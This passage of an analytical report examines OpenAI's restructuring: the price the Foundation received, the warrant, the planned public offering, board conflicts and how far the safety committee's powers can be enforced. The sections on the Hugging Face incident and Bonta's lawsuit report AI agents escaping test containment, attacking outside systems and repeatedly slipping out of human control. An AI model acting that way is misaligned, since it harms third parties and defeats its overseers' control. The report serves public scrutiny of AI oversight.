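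By the time of the trial, OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion. A 26% stake would then be worth about $222 billion, so new investors have probably diluted the Foundation's share. The valuation may also fall. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November 2026, and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections.

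The charity's old claim would also have grown, so this growth does not show that the 2025 price was fair. Once OpenAI's value passed the caps, the old claim would have grown faster than the 26% stake, because the charity would have received all of each further dollar instead of 26 cents.

OpenAI's best answer is that it could not have kept growing under the old structure. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that normal investors would have avoided an OpenAI that kept the caps, so the old claim would have covered most of the profits of a much weaker company. If so, the worked example overstates the old claim's value, because it assumes that OpenAI would have been worth $0.5 trillion under either structure.

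Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he did not see why OpenAI also had to lift the caps on existing investors. He was not impressed by the threat that they would demand refunds, since they had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion and would have been giving up a large gain. This is a good objection, but it is weaker for Microsoft, which had the power to object to the restructuring and gave it up as part of the deal. OpenAI may have had to pay something for Microsoft's consent, but it has not published the figures needed to judge how much of that payment should have come from the charity.

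### Whether anyone independent checked

Aguilar and Bracy (2026), leaders of EyesOnOpenAI member groups, wrote in July in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that "no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received fair value." California Attorney General Bonta's memorandum gives this claim some support, since he relied on OpenAI's word that the price was fair.

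But at least one independent firm, Moelis & Company, examined the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice had hired it to help "fully analyze the proposed transaction." Analysts from Moelis and lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman supported the state's fraud and consumer protection director, Owen Lefkon, in his talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). California's memorandum also mentions Bonta's "advisors," without naming them or saying whether any were financial experts. OpenAI's board may have had a valuation too, since its December 2024 plan called for one from independent financial advisers, but the memorandum does not name such an adviser or attach an opinion.

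Aguilar and Bracy overstate their case if they mean that nobody independent reviewed the price. But they are right that the public has no confirmation that the price was fair, because Delaware did not publish Moelis's valuation or say what the bank concluded.

In its April 2025 petition, published by the San Francisco Foundation, the coalition said that in the health-care conversions of the 1990s, California had demanded that new foundations be funded through "a full and fair valuation" of the charitable assets. The standard in paragraph 22, "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view," is looser. A price can be reasonable, falling within a defensible range, without being the most the charity could have obtained.

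Two law professors argued about the price at the trial. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both a 2023 deal with Microsoft and the 2025 recapitalization without properly evaluating what it got in return. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. Microsoft's lawyer asked him whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more money, according to Piedmont Exedra.

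John Coates of Harvard Law School, testifying for OpenAI, rejected Schizer's view that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly. He said some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). That is a serious weakness in a claim about price, but it shows only that Schizer had not proved the price unfair. The jury never reached the question.

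### The warrant and the incentive to hurry

The tenfold rise that triggers the warrant would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, even if it issued no new shares. The $26.8 billion in share rights on the Foundation's tax filing is probably the warrant's estimated value, because the Chinese report describes the holdings as equity and warrants. If so, the warrant added almost a fifth to the value of the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025.

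Adding this sum to the new stake in the worked example would not show that the exchange was fair. The warrant has value only because OpenAI might become worth more than $5 trillion, and in that case the old claim would also have paid enormous amounts. A fair comparison would have to include that possibility when valuing the old claim too.

Not For Private Gain worries about speed because the warrant has a deadline. The old claim rewarded success whenever it came, but under the warrant the Foundation gets nothing extra if the company reaches the target in year 16. The members of the Safety and Security Committee, who can delay a risky model, also oversee a charity that could lose tens of billions of dollars if the company misses the date. Even under the mission-only rule, they could easily persuade themselves that more money for the Foundation serves the mission.

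For now the pressure is probably weak. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires average growth of about 17% a year, and a delay of a few months in 2027 would hardly change the odds of reaching the target. A delay would matter much more if OpenAI were close to the target late in the period. The exact terms could also change the incentive. OpenAI's announcement refers to a tenfold increase "after 15 years," which might mean that only the price at the end counts, while Not For Private Gain interprets the condition as a tenfold increase at any time within the 15 years.

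### What a public offering would change

OpenAI filed for an initial public offering in June 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). By September, the offering was expected in 2027 or sooner, according to press reports. It would give the Foundation's shares a daily market price and make them much easier to sell. Mowshowitz calculated that the stake could be worth up to $260 billion at a $1 trillion valuation, before dilution from the new shares.

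The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board through its Class N shares. Aguilar and Bracy consider this a risk for investors, who would own a company controlled by a charity with no financial interest in its share price. It could also help the charity's mission, since a Foundation that had sold those shares would have less reason to hurry a release.

EyesOnOpenAI took its complaint about the price to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees public offerings. In a letter that Aguilar and Bracy described that July, the coalition asked the commission to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks and what they could cost investors. Aguilar and Bracy also wanted the commission to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI did so. They warned that a court or another regulator might find that the charity had received too little equity and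 order OpenAI to give it more. If that happened after an offering, public shareholders would bear part of the cost. The commission was meanwhile proposing to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies going public.

A prospectus would probably have to describe the warrant, because it could dilute other shareholders. The prospectus might not disclose the old profit caps, which no longer apply, though the public would need them to value what the charity gave up.

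The Foundation's stake could also shrink if OpenAI gives shares to the federal government. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the government a 5% stake, but it has not said whose shares it would use. If it issued new ones, every owner's stake would shrink proportionally, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to about 24.7%. If the shares came from the Foundation alone, its stake would fall to 21% and the other owners' stakes would not change.

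## Whether nonprofit control and the safety committee's authority can be enforced

The Foundation's control of the company depends on whether someone will act when OpenAI breaks a commitment, not on how much of the company the Foundation owns. The state can sue, and the Foundation can use its shares and contracts, but members of the public mostly have to persuade one of them to act.

### Who can go to court

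The California memorandum is between Attorney General Bonta's office and the charity. The company is not a party, although many of the commitments describe what it will do. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, part of the business, signed for the charity. If the company breaks a commitment, Bonta can ask the San Francisco court to hold the charity to the agreement, and the charity would then have to make the company comply.

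Bonta also keeps his general power over charities. The Foundation's directors owe legal duties to the mission and the public, and Not For Private Gain argued that an attorney general could sue if they kept company directors who undermined the mission. The same would apply if the Safety and Security Committee let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Jennings can enforce Delaware's nearly identical conditions.

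The Foundation can remove the company's directors, withhold its approval for major changes and enforce its contracts with the company. But to use these powers, its board would have to confront a company that most of the board's members also direct.

Members of the public cannot enforce the memorandum. California's Corporations Code lets only certain parties sue for breach of charitable trust: the charity, its insiders, people with a property or contractual interest in the assets, the Attorney General, and anyone he authorizes to sue in the state's name. That provision covers charities incorporated in California, and OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware, but American charity law generally restricts such suits similarly.

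Some critics are trying to use the Unfair Competition Law, which covers businesses in general and so does not require standing under charity law. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under it over AI agents that had escaped human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had signed Not For Private Gain's statements. The groups must show that they lost money or property, which an advocacy group can sometimes do by pointing to resources it spent responding to the practice. If they win, the court would not be enforcing OpenAI's promises to the state, because the suit relies on general business law.

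### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain wrote that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire company directors is "effectively meaningless." Like Public Citizen, it warned that this power would mostly protect the company's leaders from shareholders. Not For Private Gain cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such powers as a possible defense against Musk's takeover bid.

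The mission-only rule partly addresses this objection. On safety questions, a director who sits on both boards has the same duty in each role, because neither role allows considering shareholders' returns. The two duties can still conflict on other matters, such as how many staff the company must lend the Foundation.

But the rule governs what directors consider, which outsiders can rarely prove. A board that wanted to release a model for the revenue could record as its reason that wide access benefits humanity. The memorandum does not require the committee to record the reasons for its decisions. The annual training on directors' duties is an even weaker safeguard, because the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, and training cannot remove a financial interest.

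Several directors have such interests. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain listed six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of them on the company's board:

- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
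- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers.

Of the company's nine directors, only Altman is an employee or manager. The other eight can count as independent if the board decides that their outside interests could not compromise their judgment. If all six ties disqualified directors, only three of the nine would be independent, and OpenAI would be breaking its promise of an independent majority. Disqualifying Vélez and Vince would be harsh, since a bank that buys OpenAI's products gains little from an unsafe release. Altman's and D'Angelo's interests are more troubling.

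Both men hold shares in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which EyesOnOpenAI published in October 2026. The coalition put Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion in total. In its May letter to Bonta, it argued that the Cerebras holdings triggered OpenAI's own disclosure policy and section 5233 of the Corporations Code, as Russell reported. Under that section, a charity's board generally has to know about a director's interest and conclude that the charity could not reasonably get better terms elsewhere.

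Section 5233 may not apply, because it covers deals made by California charities, and the buyer here was apparently OpenAI's business. The memorandum's requirement of "robust" conflict-of-interest policies is more relevant, but OpenAI has not published the details of its policy. The shareholdings also do not show that OpenAI paid too much.

Other shareholders are a smaller threat to the Foundation's control. They can dismiss at most three of the nine company directors in a year, and the Foundation appoints the replacements. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, two-thirds of the votes would be enough. Selling would free the Foundation from financial pressure but make it easier for investors to remove directors who put the mission first.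 Investors could not remove the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, because he is not on the company's board.

### What counts as "safety and security"

The committee's approval right covers company actions "relating to safety and security," and the mission-only rule uses nearly the same words. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets this wording. The details are in the 2024 board resolution and the contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which was public when Not For Private Gain wrote its September review. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" from before the restructuring, but outsiders do not know what that practice was. Bonta can check the contract's terms because he is entitled to a copy, but the public cannot.

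OpenAI's managers and directors have the first say on whether something is a safety issue, and therefore on whether the strictest rule applies to them. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is an example, because supplying AI to the military could be a safety issue or an ordinary sale. If OpenAI treats it as a sale, directors may weigh the revenue and the safety committee may never see it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say whether the committee had reviewed the contract.

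OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its public policy on when a model is safe to release. As of September 2026, the current version dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the safety committee's power to halt a release. It also left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later update. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, paused much of the work on them and promised to revise the policy. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for the pause but objected that the safeguards should have come first.

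OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law. If OpenAI violates this policy, the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the memorandum lists no fines. But the policy mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to others, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside the company.

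### A part-time committee

When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. He thought that whether the role was meaningful would depend on who the committee's members were and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, said the committee needed more independence.

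The safety committee also appears to need staff, since its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone working full-time on oversight of the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial in May, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

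Taylor was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation does not need to do itself. But the committee's job is to check the company's safety decisions, and it can hardly do that if it relies on the company for all its information and analysis.

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its commitment to give the Foundation staff and resources. The fault may lie more with the Foundation, whose board makes the final decision on what the company must supply. If the board never asked for safety staff, the company did not break this commitment, but the directors may have neglected their duty of oversight.

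### The first year's record

Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee uses its power, and it counts against the charge that the committee is a rubber stamp. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had in practice delayed models on many other occasions. He also said that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may predate the agreement, since the committee already existed.

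The other main sign of progress is the appointment of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, since Not For Private Gain had asked for a second Foundation-only director with relevant expertise. EyesOnOpenAI dismissed it as the bare minimum, made about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over safety.

The coalition could have made a stricter argument based on OpenAI's promise that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. That could mean removing someone who already sat on both boards from the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap more than adding a newcomer did.

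Not For Private Gain finished its September review before the appointment. It rated 20 commitments, grouped here by result:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Committee's contractual approval right; regular meetings with the state |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teens and others |
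| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 | Conflict-of-interest policies; annual report; second Foundation-only director |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; staff and resources; majority of independent directors |

The group found no definite breach. But "presumed compliant" mostly means that it found no public sign of a violation, and the Foundation's control depends partly on the three commitments the group doubted most.

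The annual report on the company's progress toward its mission could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI had not published one by the September review. The report is due "at least annually," which could mean by October 28, the first anniversary of the restructuring, or once per calendar year. The memorandum does not say what the report must cover, so OpenAI could publish one without mentioning the safety committee.

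EyesOnOpenAI was harsher in October, concluding that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." It overstated its case on safety by writing that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. Two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024.

The coalition also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from the short description of the mission in its tax filings. This may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not break the agreement. OpenAI promised to keep the mission stated in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no announced change to that mission. The OpenAI Charter, which the company must also publish, still lists long-term safety among its principles.

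### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI did not realize its agents were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, they connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that stopping was "not required," and they resumed testing on July 7, after the agents had crashed an internal server. Not For Private Gain argued that the agreement was meant to govern safety decisions like these, and that the decisions cast doubt on whether the company was following the mission-only rule.

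The incident exposed a gap in the agreement, whose mission-only rule binds directors and committee members but not the employees who made these decisions. The committee's best-known power, halting a release, was also of little use because the danger came from internal testing. The committee does oversee safety practices during development, so it could have demanded better containment if it knew of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about them. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

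### Bonta's lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30. On November 16 he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

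Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, claiming that its testing interferes with rights the public shares. Neither claim requires him to prove that OpenAI broke the memorandum, and he does not mention it in the complaint's introduction. But the Unfair Competition Law allows him to rely on violations of other laws, so he could still bring in charity law.

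He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each person OpenAI misled. OpenAI has annualized revenue of about $50 billion, so the order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

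OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

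OpenAI is right that other companies have the same problem, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Not For Private Gain nevertheless considered OpenAI's incident the most serious. Similar failures at competitors also do not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

Bonta sued OpenAI about four months after the attack, and defenders of the agreement can point out that his promise not to object to the restructuring did not stop him. When he made that promise, he also said he would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. But he could have brought the same two claims against an AI company with no controlling charity and no agreement with the state. Public Citizen and its allies are using the Unfair Competition Law against four such companies. At least eight other states had sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT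 before Bonta did.

The investigation also raises doubts about the agreement's information provisions. OpenAI had promised regular meetings and "timely information about its operations." Bonta alleges that the company "thwarted" his investigation and answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, the meetings did not give him the information he needed, and the subpoenas added little.

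Bonta had practical reasons not to use the memorandum. The Unfair Competition Law lets him sue the company directly and seek penalties without proving what directors were thinking. He wrote in a newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety." If the directors did that for the sake of investors' returns, they broke the mission-only rule. Bonta would need evidence of how the board and the committee reached their decisions to enforce that rule, and he could use the lawsuit to demand it.
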